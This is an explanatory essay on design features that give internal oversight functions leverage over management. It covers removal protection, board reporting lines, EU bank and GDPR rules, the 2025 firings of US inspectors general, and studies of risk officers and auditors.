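# Design features that give internal oversight functions real leverage over management

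## What internal oversight functions do, and what can make them weak

An internal oversight function is a unit or officer that checks and, where necessary, constrains what the rest of an organisation does. Banks, drug makers, airlines, power companies and government departments all have them, often because a law or a regulator requires it. Companies that develop advanced AI have created similar roles and bodies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee. Oversight staff usually draw their salaries from the organisation they check, and it is an open question how far they can restrain its executives.

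Four kinds of oversight function recur across industries. Internal auditors examine, mostly after the fact, whether an organisation's controls work. An auditor at a bank might pull two hundred mortgage files from the past year, check that someone verified each borrower's income, and report the failures to the board. Compliance officers check that the organisation follows laws and rules. One at a drug maker reads an advertisement before it runs and tells the sales team to strike a claim that the regulator never approved. Risk managers watch for potential losses that no single transaction would reveal. A bank's risk manager adds up all the bank's loans to property developers and warns that the total is close to the limit. Safety units look for physical hazards. A safety engineer at a chemical plant inspects the relief valves before a restart and tells the plant manager that two have corroded.

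### The three lines model

Most large companies describe these jobs with the three lines model. The first line is the people who take and manage risks day to day, such as loan officers and their bosses. The second line is specialists, chiefly risk managers and compliance officers, who monitor and challenge the first line, for example by asking whether a bank's lending standards are slipping. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance, meaning a judgement independent of management on whether the first two lines are doing their work.

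Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from the risk-software vendor Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, spread the idea with a 2013 paper and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. In July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 version with a new statement, which keeps the core structure, according to Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026). Bank supervisors still use the older name, as in *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision.

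The two bodies describe the second line differently. The Basel Committee groups risk management, compliance and internal audit as "control functions", each with a responsibility independent from management. The paper the IIA used until July 2026 treated second-line roles as part of management and "never fully independent" from it, whatever their reporting lines. The IIA's description fits the Basel Committee's own rules fairly well. Under the Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), compliance officers normally report to senior management and go directly to the board "when necessary". They are independent of the business lines but much less so of senior management.

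In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, a commentary on the 2026 statement, Norman Marks complains that the second line has become too broad to mean much. The IIA now describes it as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Compliance and safety units fit that description, but so do the finance department and corporate security, and Marks asks what decision by a board or a senior manager the model would change. His question is fair, because the model classifies people by what they do, and that classification gives none of them the authority to stop anything. Financial firms have had trouble with the model too. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, records that recurring problems, large and small, periodically made the model look badly designed, badly implemented or both.

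### The employer's hold over the checker

Internal oversight can be weak because the people whose decisions a checker examines, or their close colleagues, often hired her, set her pay and decide whether she gets promoted. Suppose a bank's risk manager wants to halt lending to property developers in November, when the lending desk is a few weeks from meeting its annual target. Halting the loans would cost the bank a calculable sum this year, while the losses she fears are uncertain and would fall in a later year, perhaps under a different chief executive. Even if nobody threatens her, she can predict how the objection will look in her next review, and she may soften her memo or wait until January to send it.

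Bank supervisors evidently expect that risk managers will sometimes not tell the board about disagreements with senior management. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the head of internal audit should inform the board if senior management and the risk managers differ significantly over how much risk the bank faces and the risk managers have not told the board themselves.

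The standard remedy for internal audit is to make it answer to the board rather than to management. The IIA wants the board to hire and fire the chief auditor, approve and fund the audit plan, and meet the auditor without management present. This helps, but the board may also be poorly placed to check management. *The Three Lines Model*, a 2020 explainer from the IIA, describes board members who commonly meet a few times a year, have other jobs, and leave the running of the organisation to management. The IIA also acknowledges that in some countries the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it. The board that is supposed to protect the auditor then includes the person with the most reason to dislike her findings.

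### Leverage and the qualities people mistake for it

Leverage is the ability of an oversight function to change a decision that management would otherwise have made. A compliance officer whose advice the chief executive always follows still has no leverage if she only recommends what he had already decided to do. Leverage is not good in itself, since an officer who blocks sound projects for bad reasons has a lot of leverage.

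Independence is freedom from control by the people whose decisions the function checks, and it comes in degrees. Competence is the knowledge and experience to judge the matter at hand. Access to information is the ability to open files and question staff. Supervisory standards do not always separate the three. The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) lists access to information and personnel as one of four elements of independence, alongside formal status, a head with overall responsibility, and freedom from conflicting duties. The Committee's 2026 guidelines on compliance still place access under independence. For internal audit, the Committee gives independence and professional competence a principle each, and it separates independence from objectivity, an unbiased attitude of mind. These finer distinctions are more useful here because a function can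 have one of these qualities and lack another.

American prosecutors come closer to asking about leverage itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a 2017 list of questions for judging companies under investigation, has separate entries on the experience of compliance staff, their direct lines to the board, and the part compliance has played in the company's strategic and operational decisions. Only the last entry concerns leverage, and a company could do very well on the first two even if compliance had played no part in its decisions.

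In an invented example, a bank's chief auditor answers to the board, and the chief executive cannot dismiss her. She knows mortgage lending thoroughly and can open any file. In March she reports that loan officers are skipping the income checks. The board thanks her, and management accepts the finding and promises to fix the problem by June. The deadline then slips to December, and the loan officers keep skipping the checks. Her independence, competence and access have not changed the bank's lending decisions.

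The reverse can also happen, where a risk manager has leverage but hardly any independence. At another invented bank, the risk manager works for the head of trading, who sets her bonus, but he trusts her judgement and drops any trade she dislikes. Her leverage lasts only as long as he trusts her, and it is likely to fail when he badly wants a trade.

Independence and power over decisions are also in some tension, at least as the auditing profession understands them. The IIA protects internal auditors' independence partly by keeping them out of management's decisions, reasoning that nobody can give an independent opinion on a decision she helped to make. The explainer counts second-line officers who set limits or make policy as part of management, because they take part in its work. If that is right, internal audit has the strongest claim to independence but cannot halt anything itself and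 must work by persuading the board, while an officer who can refuse a transaction has taken on a share of management's job. A designer who wants both qualities has to give an officer power over a decision and keep the others responsible for it from controlling her.

### Offices that exist for show

Sociologists of organisations use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does in practice. Oversight functions are prone to it because outsiders reward a firm for having one. Regulators, investors and prosecutors can easily see that a company has appointed a chief compliance officer, published her mandate and given her a reporting line to the board. They cannot easily see whether anyone changed a plan because of her. A firm can therefore create the office and get credit for it without changing how it makes decisions. This can happen even when executives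 act in good faith, because they may want a strong office in general but resent each particular objection. Prosecutors are aware of the problem. The law firm Winston & Strawn read the Justice Department's 2017 questions as a sign that the government will look beyond a company's "paper program" to how the programme operates. One of the three fundamental questions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) is whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively".

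### Five features that might supply leverage

A place on the organisation chart does not settle the matter. In the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence*, a policy paper from the British auditors' institute, the model is "not a silver bullet", and much also depends on the auditors' standing, scope and resources. A wrong position in the structure, on the other hand, can fatally undermine them. Five formal features are the main candidates for giving an oversight function leverage that executives cannot withdraw at will:

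- Removal protection limits who may dismiss the head of the function, on what grounds, or with what notice.
- The reporting line determines who approves the function's mandate, plan, budget and head, which may be someone other than the executive who handles its daily management.
- Resources are the money, staff and pay that let the function do its work without asking favours of the people it checks.
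- Decision rights range from a right to give advice, through co-signature (an action needs the consent of two or more named people), to a veto, which blocks the action until the holder consents.
- Escalation rights allow an officer to take a disagreement past her own superior, to a higher body or to an outside authority.

All five are set by written rules, so each can be decoupled from practice. For example, a company can grant a veto to somebody who will never dare to use it.

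### Why leverage is hard to measure

The benefit of a successful objection is hard to see because no accident happens. If a safety engineer persuades the plant manager to replace corroded valves, the plant starts up a week late. The lost production appears in the accounts, but nobody can show that the old valves would have failed.

The number of objections is a poor measure of leverage. A bank's risk manager may refuse no trades in a year because traders know she would refuse anything over the limit and never bring her such a trade, or because they have learned that they can bypass her. Her leverage is very high in the first case and close to nil in the second. The number of problems found is also ambiguous. If one company's auditors report ninety control failures and another's report thirty, the first company may have worse controls or better auditors.

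Comparing firms that have strong oversight functions with firms that do not can be misleading, because firms choose how strong to make them. A bank with a cautious board is likely to appoint a senior risk officer, but the board is also likely to avoid reckless lending anyway, so a researcher could credit the officer with results that came from the board's caution. The comparison can also understate the benefits of oversight, because companies often enlarge their compliance departments after a scandal, and some of the largest departments will then belong to companies with poor records. To isolate the effect of an oversight function, a researcher needs a change in the function that did not come from the firm itself, such as a law that imposed the same feature on every firm at once, although firms would still decide how seriously to comply.

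Surveys of oversight officers' influence record the officers' own opinions, which may be biased in either direction. A compliance head may overstate her influence because admitting that nobody listens to her reflects on her as well as on her employer, or understate it because she wants a larger budget. Surveys also miss the officers who objected, lost and resigned. The Justice Department's 2017 list includes a question about staff turnover in compliance, which is a sensible way to look for them.

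Better evidence would come from records of what management proposed in individual decisions, what the officer said against it, and what management then did. Some such records exist. The Basel Committee wants bank boards to keep records of their deliberations, including dissenting opinions, and to make them available to the supervisor when required. Outsiders seldom see these records until something has gone badly wrong and an inquiry or a court obtains them. The public therefore learns mostly about cases in which the objection failed or nobody made one, and much less about how often a quiet objection succeeds.

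## Appointment and protection from dismissal

Of the five features, protection from dismissal most directly affects how an officer weighs the personal risk of objecting. The risk manager who holds back her memo until January fears the consequences of objecting in November, and a rule that makes her harder to dismiss should make her more willing to send it. How much more willing depends on the details of the rule and on how she was appointed.

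### The parts of a removal rule

Appointment comes first because a chief executive who cannot dismiss an oversight officer may still be able to choose a docile one. Some laws give outsiders a say in appointments. One example is CRD VI, the latest revision of the Capital Requirements Directive, which is the main EU law on how banks govern themselves. It sets requirements for senior staff such as heads of risk and has supervisors assess some senior appointees in advance, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *CRD6* (2024).

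A fixed-term appointment gives the least protection near its end if management decides whether to renew it. Suppose a bank appoints its head of risk for five years and the chief executive decides on renewal. In the fifth year he can remove her by letting her appointment lapse, and no rule about dismissal will apply. A single long term without renewal avoids this, but it leaves the bank stuck for longer with someone who turns out to be bad at the job.

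Whoever appraises the oversight officer also creates the record that can be used to justify dismissing her. If the chief executive rates her as uncooperative two years in a row, he can give the board a documented case for removing her without mentioning the objection that annoyed him.

The rule on removal must specify who decides, what reasons are sufficient, whose consent the decision-maker needs, and how much notice they must give. A list of permitted reasons lets a court check whether a dismissal was allowed. A consent requirement involves other people, who may or may not side with the chief executive. A notice period gives others time to protest but leaves the decision with the same person.

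If the employer breaks the rule, the dismissal might be void, so that the officer still holds her post. She might receive compensation, or the employer might pay a fine. The employer might also face little consequence.

### When an officer will object

A simple inequality captures what protection can do. An officer objects if

qB > dL

where q is the chance that objecting averts the harm, B is the value she places on averting it, d is the chance that she loses her job for objecting, and L is what she would lose with it. Dividing both sides by B gives a threshold: she objects only when q exceeds dL/B.

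For example, if B is 20 and L is 10, in the same units, and d is 0.4, objecting has an expected loss of 4, and she needs a q above 4/20, or 20%. If a removal rule cuts d to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 1 and the threshold to 5%. A risk manager who thinks her memo has a 10% chance of stopping a reckless lending programme would therefore write it only if the rule were in place.

Officers don't actually make this calculation, but it shows the limits of removal protection. The rule changes only d. If the chief executive picks an officer whose B is 2 rather than 20, she will object only if her chance of success is above 50%, even when d is 0.1. If the board routinely ignores her and q is 2%, she stays silent with or without the rule. L covers more than salary, since she may struggle to find another job and, if the company pays partly in shares, may forfeit some of them when she leaves. The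 inequality omits punishments short of dismissal, such as a smaller bonus or being left out of a meeting.

### Board consent: control heads at EU banks

Under Article 76(6) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, as quoted from the Council of the European Union's text, a bank may not remove the heads of its risk management, compliance and internal audit functions "without prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function". This body is the supervisory board or, where a bank has a single board, the directors in their role of overseeing the executives. Before the CRD VI amendments, the rule was in Article 76(5) and protected only the head of risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member states until 10 January 2026 to write the change into national law, and it applied from the next day.

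The article does not list acceptable reasons for removal. A board may approve a removal because the officer is incompetent or because the chief executive finds her irritating, so the protection depends largely on the quality of the board. CRD VI addresses the worst case, in which the chief executive chairs the board that is supposed to protect her. Clifford Chance notes that supervisors can no longer authorise one person to hold both posts. Even a friendly board makes removal somewhat harder, because the chief executive has to explain himself to people who may ask what the head of risk had been objecting to.

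If a bank ignores the rule, its supervisor can penalize the bank and the individuals responsible under national law. For certain breaches, the directive requires that supervisors be able to fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover and a person up to €5 million. These breaches include failing to have the governance arrangements that the supervisor has required. The directive does not name the removal of a control head without the board's consent among them, so it is unclear whether a single improper dismissal could lead to fines that large. It also does not list reinstatement as a measure, so the dismissed officer's remedies depend on national employment law.

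CRD VI also extends penalties to senior control staff. An officer who might be personally liable for a breach can therefore add the expected penalty for keeping quiet to the left-hand side of the inequality. With the illustrative numbers, a 5% chance of a loss of 10 would lower the unprotected threshold from 20% to 17.5%. That is a modest change, and a frightened officer might object to everything to have the objections on file.

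### Limits on the reasons: data protection officers

EU law protects data protection officers, who advise an organisation on its handling of personal data and monitor whether it complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mondaq's *Dismissal of the data protection officer from office* paraphrases Article 38(3) as saying that the officer may not be "dismissed or disadvantaged on grounds of the performance of his duties". The ban therefore also covers lesser penalties for performing those duties, such as a smaller bonus.

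A ban on dismissing officers for doing their job is hard to enforce because violations are hard to prove. An employer who wants to remove an officer for objecting will seldom write that down, and will cite "restructuring" instead. German law largely solves this problem by limiting the grounds for dismissal. An employer that is required to have a data protection officer can dismiss her only for reasons serious enough to justify termination without notice, according to ETUC's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v. FC*, a trade union case summary. This applies even if the dismissal is unrelated to her duties.

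One case shows why the stricter rule matters. LH was head of legal affairs at the German company Leistritz and also its data protection officer. In July 2018 the company gave her notice, citing a restructuring in which it would outsource her roles. The German courts found that a restructuring was not just cause, according to Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*. Leistritz appealed, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a national rule could go so much further than the GDPR. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court accepted the German rule in principle. Under the GDPR alone, LH would have had to show that the company dismissed her because of her data protection work, and nothing in Wiggin's account suggests that she had fallen out with anyone over it.

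The judges added the condition that national protection must not undermine the aims of the GDPR. Conventus Law reads the ruling as requiring the officer to remain competent for the work. On that reading, a rule that kept an incapable officer in her post would breach the condition.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same rule in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). FC was the data protection officer at X-FAB, a German company, and also chaired its works council, which represents employees. X-FAB dismissed him as data protection officer with immediate effect. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR* records that it did so at the request of the state's data protection authority. He sued for a declaration that he still held the post, and the lower courts agreed with him. The Court of Justice again allowed the German rule. It added that a conflict of interest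 can exist where an officer's other duties have him determine why and how the organisation processes personal data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO’s Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023). It left the German courts to decide whether FC had such a conflict. Protection this strong can delay even a removal that the outside regulator wants, whether or not the regulator is right.

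### Notice with reasons: US inspectors general

Inspectors general audit and investigate American federal agencies from the inside, and report to Congress as well as to the agency head. The president can remove one without proving misconduct or incompetence, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice together with "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by Law & Crime. Congress added the requirement after Donald Trump, in his first term, fired inspectors general with no explanation beyond a loss of confidence. A president who must put a specific reason in writing may hesitate if he has only a bad one, and members of Congress have a month to object.

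On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. The eight who later sued had received identical two-sentence emails that gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The dismissals left only two cabinet departments with an inspector general. Agency heads then cut off the fired inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had received neither notice of the dismissals nor the reasons for them.

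The eight inspectors general sued on 12 February, asking the court to declare the dismissals ineffective and award back pay. The government replied that the president could remove them without showing cause or waiting 30 days. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" under the Constitution and that the narrow exceptions did not cover inspectors general.

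Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September, eight months after the emails. She wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025), but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. A court will order this kind of reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. She reasoned that even if the notice rule was constitutional, being unable to work for 30 days was not such a harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). The president could also send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove the same people a month later. At a hearing in March, she had raised the possibility that he would put them on leave as soon as they returned.

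The delay had also made reinstatement harder. By the end of May, Trump had nominated successors for four of the eight posts, and the nomination for the Department of Veterans Affairs moved forward in June. By then the Senate, which should have had a month to question the removals, was considering the replacements.

Reyes postponed the constitutional question and the claims for other remedies until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026, the Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). That does not clearly settle the inspectors' case, because the commissioner had relied on a law that limited the reasons for firing her, whereas the 2022 amendment requires only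 notice and an explanation. The ruling is unlikely to have helped the inspectors, though, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists their suit as ongoing.

Protection from dismissal has so far lasted better for lower-level federal employees. For now, an ordinary auditor in an inspector general's office may be harder to fire than the inspector general. In October 2026 another federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's argument that the civil service law usurps the president's power. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). An appeals court was due to hear a related case that autumn about two fired immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

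### What protection is worth without a remedy

The 2022 amendment failed completely in its hardest test, a mass dismissal. That does not prove that the rule never deters, because nobody can count the inspectors general whom a president considered firing but kept. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Greenblatt, a former inspector general who once chaired the inspectors' joint council, argued that a court's recognition of the violation matters in a nation of laws. It may well matter to voters or to a later Congress, but it had not returned any of the eight plaintiffs to their jobs.

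A remedy can change an officer's calculation by lowering d, the chance that she is dismissed, or L, her loss if she is. Penalties for whoever dismisses her unlawfully lower d, and reinstatement or compensation lowers L. In the illustrative case, a court that reliably restored half her loss would reduce L from 10 to 5 and the threshold from 20% to 10%, the same effect as halving the chance of dismissal. A right to notice alone lowers L by about a month's pay. It lowers d only if whoever dismisses her expects to face consequences for skipping the notice, and after January 2025 the next inspectors general have little reason to think he will.

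Reyes's reasoning also links the remedy to the removal rule, because a court must determine what an officer was entitled to before it can restore what she lost. Under a notice rule she was entitled to 30 days, whereas the German rule entitles her to the job until the employer has a serious reason to dismiss her, which is why FC could ask the court to declare that he still had his. A strong remedy alone therefore cannot fix a weak removal rule, since there may be very little to restore. Keeping the officer in post, with her access intact, until a court or board had ruled would protect her better than a longer notice period that the employer can ignore.

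General legal protections may not fill the gap. Jacqueline Smith was the ombudsman of *Stars and Stripes*, the American military newspaper, and her job included defending its editorial independence. In April 2026 she published a column criticising a Pentagon policy on what the paper could print. Less than two weeks later she received notice of dismissal, although her term ran until December. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Fails to Kill Lawsuit From Fired 'Stars and Stripes' Watchdog* (2026), a tabloid account based on court documents, reports that the judge refused to reinstate her, partly because she appeared to have written the column as part of her official duties. American free-speech law protects public employees mainly when they speak as private citizens, though the judge questioned whether that rule should apply to journalism and let her suit continue. An oversight officer who objects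 is usually doing her job, so the law tends not to protect her when she needs it. The GDPR handles this better, since it protects the data protection officer specifically for performing her tasks.

### Two banks: a disputed dismissal and an empty post

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. In February 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue, Moore submitted written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control, and he believed he was dismissed for raising these concerns. He also said that his successor came from sales and had never worked in risk management.

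HBOS replied that Moore had lost his post in a reorganisation, and that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's external auditor, which makes its finding less convincing, though not necessarily wrong. Crosby also denied the allegations, and resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after they became public. Moore had settled his legal claim against the bank on confidential terms, which reduced his L but kept his warning from the public and others who needed to know about it for more than four years.

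Of these European rules, the German one would have helped Moore most, because on the reasoning in the Leistritz case a reorganisation would not have been enough to justify dismissing him. A rule like Article 76(6) would have forced Crosby to seek the board's approval, but the board might have given it. A ban on dismissing someone for doing his job would have led to the argument the two sides had anyway, over whether the reorganisation was the real reason. Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, since his complaints were chiefly about selling to retail customers and much of the bank's eventual loss came from corporate lending.

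Protection from dismissal does not help when the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for several months of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision of the bank. Interest rates were rising fast in those months, and the bank's large holdings of long-dated bonds were losing value. The bank failed in March 2023. The vacancy probably did not cause the failure, since the bank had bought most of the bonds earlier, but it left nobody with the rank and the specific duty to press the issue while there was still time to act.

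A long vacancy can also suit an executive who would never dare to dismiss anyone, because a deputy who is filling in and hopes for the permanent job has more to lose by objecting than almost anybody. Article 76(6) sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. A board could set one, and give the deputy the same protection from removal while they fill in.

### The case against strong protection

Protection from dismissal also protects bad officers. A bank that can dismiss its head of risk only for something close to gross misconduct may have to keep her for years, even if she is lazy, out of date or wrong most of the time. Keeping her does harm because the bank will not appoint a better head of risk while she holds the post. Strict protection may also make boards overcautious in hiring, so that they choose someone safe and dull over someone they would have tried out if dismissal were easier.

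Protection can also encourage too many objections, because the inequality includes only the officer's costs. Suppose the bank values averting the harm at 20, as she does, and each objection costs it 3 in delay and management time. An objection is then worth making for the bank only if q is above 15%. Without protection, she speaks up only when q is above 20%, slightly too rarely. With d at 0.1, she speaks up when q is above 5%, and objections between 5% and 15% cost the bank more than they save on average. This matters less if the board can quickly hear and overrule an objection, and more if her objection automatically stops work.

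The risk of isolation is harder to deal with, and it means a removal rule could in principle leave an officer safer but less useful. Managers tend to confide in colleagues they trust, and they may not trust an officer they did not choose and cannot remove. They can answer her questions accurately and still leave her out of the early conversations in which a plan takes shape. By the time she sees it, contracts are signed and she has little chance of changing anything. Suppose an unprotected officer with good relations has a q of 25%. Her expected benefit is 5 against a cost of 4, so she objects. If protection cuts d to 0.1 but managers' distrust cuts her q to 4%, the benefit is 0.8 against a cost of 1, so she keeps quiet. These numbers are also invented, and the cases above don't show how often managers react this way.

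For public bodies, accountability is also an argument against protection from dismissal, and Soskin's brief presents it in constitutional terms. Voters can remove a president but not an inspector general. If the president cannot remove the inspector either, nobody answers to the public for how the inspector uses her powers. The argument is weaker inside a company, where the directors who decide on a removal answer to the owners.

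These objections apply most strongly to rules that restrict the grounds for removal, and much less to a requirement of board consent. If only board consent is required, a board can quickly remove a head of risk who missed three serious problems, without proving misconduct to a court, but it can also remove one who was right about all three. A company could reasonably compromise by letting the board remove an officer for poor performance if it gives written reasons and relies on an appraisal that the chief executive did not write, while barring removal for any objection the officer made in the course of the job.

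## Reporting lines to the board

Reporting lines determine what the board learns about an oversight function and how much of the function's work the board controls. A board that has to approve an oversight officer's removal can judge the request well only if it already knows her work. Otherwise, it may first hear about her from the chief executive who wants to remove her.

### The functional and the administrative line

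The head of an oversight function usually has a functional reporting line to whoever approves the function's mandate, plan, budget and head, and an administrative line to whoever handles daily matters such as expenses and hiring paperwork. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) describe both lines for internal audit. The Standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the consultancy Protiviti's *Understanding the Global Internal Audit Standards*.

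At a bank that follows the Standards, the chief auditor first drafts a charter that sets out what her function may examine and to whom it reports. Executives comment on the draft and the board approves it. She then proposes a budget, staffing and an audit plan, which might cover mortgage lending, the treasury desk and data security. The board approves these too, so a finance director who wants the treasury desk left out of this year's plan has to persuade the directors. She reports the audit results to both the board and senior management. If she and management disagree about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could affect her function's ability to do its job, she must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to step in.

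The board also authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, but it only gives senior management "input" on her appraisal and pay. A chief executive who cannot dismiss her without the board's approval can therefore still rate her poorly and cut her bonus. The inequality in the previous section left out these lesser punishments. A board could decide her pay itself, though the IIA does not ask it to.

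The IIA considers it leading practice for the chief auditor to report administratively to the chief executive, which gives her the standing to challenge other managers. It warns against having her report to the finance director while auditing the treasury desk he runs. Reporting to the chief executive avoids that conflict for any one department, but because he is responsible for the whole bank, she still has to criticize her own boss if she finds fault with its overall strategy.

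The IIA can set rules for auditors but not for directors, so it lists what boards should do as "essential conditions". If a board refuses one of them, the chief auditor must explain how the refusal could affect her work and should discuss alternatives. If she still disagrees, she may conclude that her function cannot conform to the Standards. She should then document the refusal and make the record available to the outside assessor who reviews her function. This remedy is awkward because the person whose independence is in doubt has to gather the evidence against her own employers.

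Under the IIA's definition of "board", both of the auditor's reporting lines can also lead to the same person. In an organisation with no governing body, the term can mean whoever acts as the highest authority, which can include the head of the organisation and senior management.

### Private sessions

The IIA recommends that the board meet the chief auditor without management at least once a year, and regards quarterly private sessions as leading practice. These sessions often follow an ordinary board meeting, with the auditor staying after the executives leave.

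Suppose the head of an oversight function finds that the treasury desk exceeds its trading limits most weeks. If she reports this with the finance director in the room, he can reply that the breaches are technical and that a new system will end them by spring, and directors with six more agenda items will probably move on. In private, a director can ask her whether she believes the spring date, and she can say no without contradicting a colleague to his face.

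Scheduling private sessions with the board in advance also protects the chief audit executive. If she had to request a session, the chief executive could infer that she had something to say behind his back, but he learns nothing from a session held at the end of every quarterly meeting. The IIA slightly weakens this protection by advising her to inform senior management of private discussions unless that would be inappropriate, for example because an executive has behaved improperly. If she tells an executive about every session but one, he can guess what was discussed in that one.

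### Chief risk officers in the 2007–08 crisis

The best-known evidence that the reporting line matters comes from banking. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) recorded who the chief risk officers of American banks reported to in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and measured each bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Their full sample was 372 banks, but they had reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. None of the 25 others they checked at random had published all the details they needed.

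On average, $100 invested in one of the 85 banks was worth about $74 at the end of the period. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had no chief risk officer or one who reported to somebody else. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, they estimated that a $100 investment ended up worth $24 more if the risk officer reported to the board and $28 less if the officer reported to the chief executive. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates of $24 to $33 more and $30 to $37 less. Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 combined, which averaged about 11%, was 9.5 percentage points higher when the officer reported to the board and 16.6 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

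These very large effects come from a sample of only thirteen banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. If one of the seven banks had ended the period $50 lower, the simple average for that group would have dropped by about $7. The paper's statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $7 to $41 for the gain from reporting to the board, and of almost nothing to about $55 for the loss from reporting to the chief executive.

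Each bank chose its own reporting line, so cautious boards could also explain the result. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from before the crisis, so losses in the crisis cannot have influenced that choice. But they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that changed the reporting line without otherwise affecting how the bank performed. Their data also cover share prices and profits but not decisions, so nobody can tell from them whether any of the seven officers stopped a loan.

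The risk officer's rank does not explain the result. Judging by the proportions given in the paper, all six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the bank's executive board, its top management team, as did five of the seven who reported to the directors. A seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. If the effect is real, it comes either from whom the officer reports to or from other differences between banks that choose different reporting lines.

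Aebi and colleagues recommend that the risk officer and the chief executive hold the same rank, ideally with both reporting to the board. They accept that this may reduce a bank's performance somewhat in normal times. A risk officer who can restrain lending in a boom will leave shareholders with lower returns than they could get from a less careful rival, and her caution may go unappreciated for years.

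### Auditors who soften reports to the audit committee

Reporting to the board can also make an officer less candid. In an experiment described in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed cases with varying levels of fraud risk. They reported either to management or directly to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and auditors. Those who reported to the audit committee gave lower assessments of the risk.

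Norman and colleagues attribute this to personal threat. The auditors felt more threatened when they reported a high risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, so they toned down their assessments. In 2002, after several large companies collapsed, American law had given audit committees much more authority over internal audit to protect auditors from management. The experiment suggests that this change also shifted some of the auditors' fear from management to the committee.

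An auditor who tells a manager that fraud looks likely may start a conversation that leads to better controls, whereas telling the audit committee may start a formal investigation, and her colleagues will know who started it. If she is wrong, the people who authorise her removal will have seen her mistake. In the inequality, a board line should raise q, her chance of success, because the directors can overrule management. It may also raise d, her chance of dismissal, or at least her own estimate of it.

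The experiment, unlike the bank study, rules out a cautious board as the cause of the difference. But the auditors were judging a case on paper, with no job at stake, and a lower assessment is not always a worse one. The two results are also compatible, because a warning that reaches the board may count for more even if the officer gives fewer warnings or words them more gently.

Other experimental evidence points the opposite way. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were somewhat less likely to classify a flaw in one particular process as a material weakness, the most serious category of control flaw, when management had the main influence over internal audit. That experiment varied who had influence over the function, which may matter more to an auditor than who receives a given report.

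The board's reporting line usually also stops at the head of the function, while people who answer to her do most of the checking. Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and d'Arcy (2013), in *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, tested how far internal auditors follow their chief's cues. The chief auditor's emphasis in a message could shift their judgements, especially when the task was ambiguous. With highly ambiguous tasks, the auditors eliminated significantly more controls and designed less effective processes. A chief auditor who absorbs her administrative boss's priorities can therefore pass them on to staff who don't deal with him directly.

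### The auditor's next job

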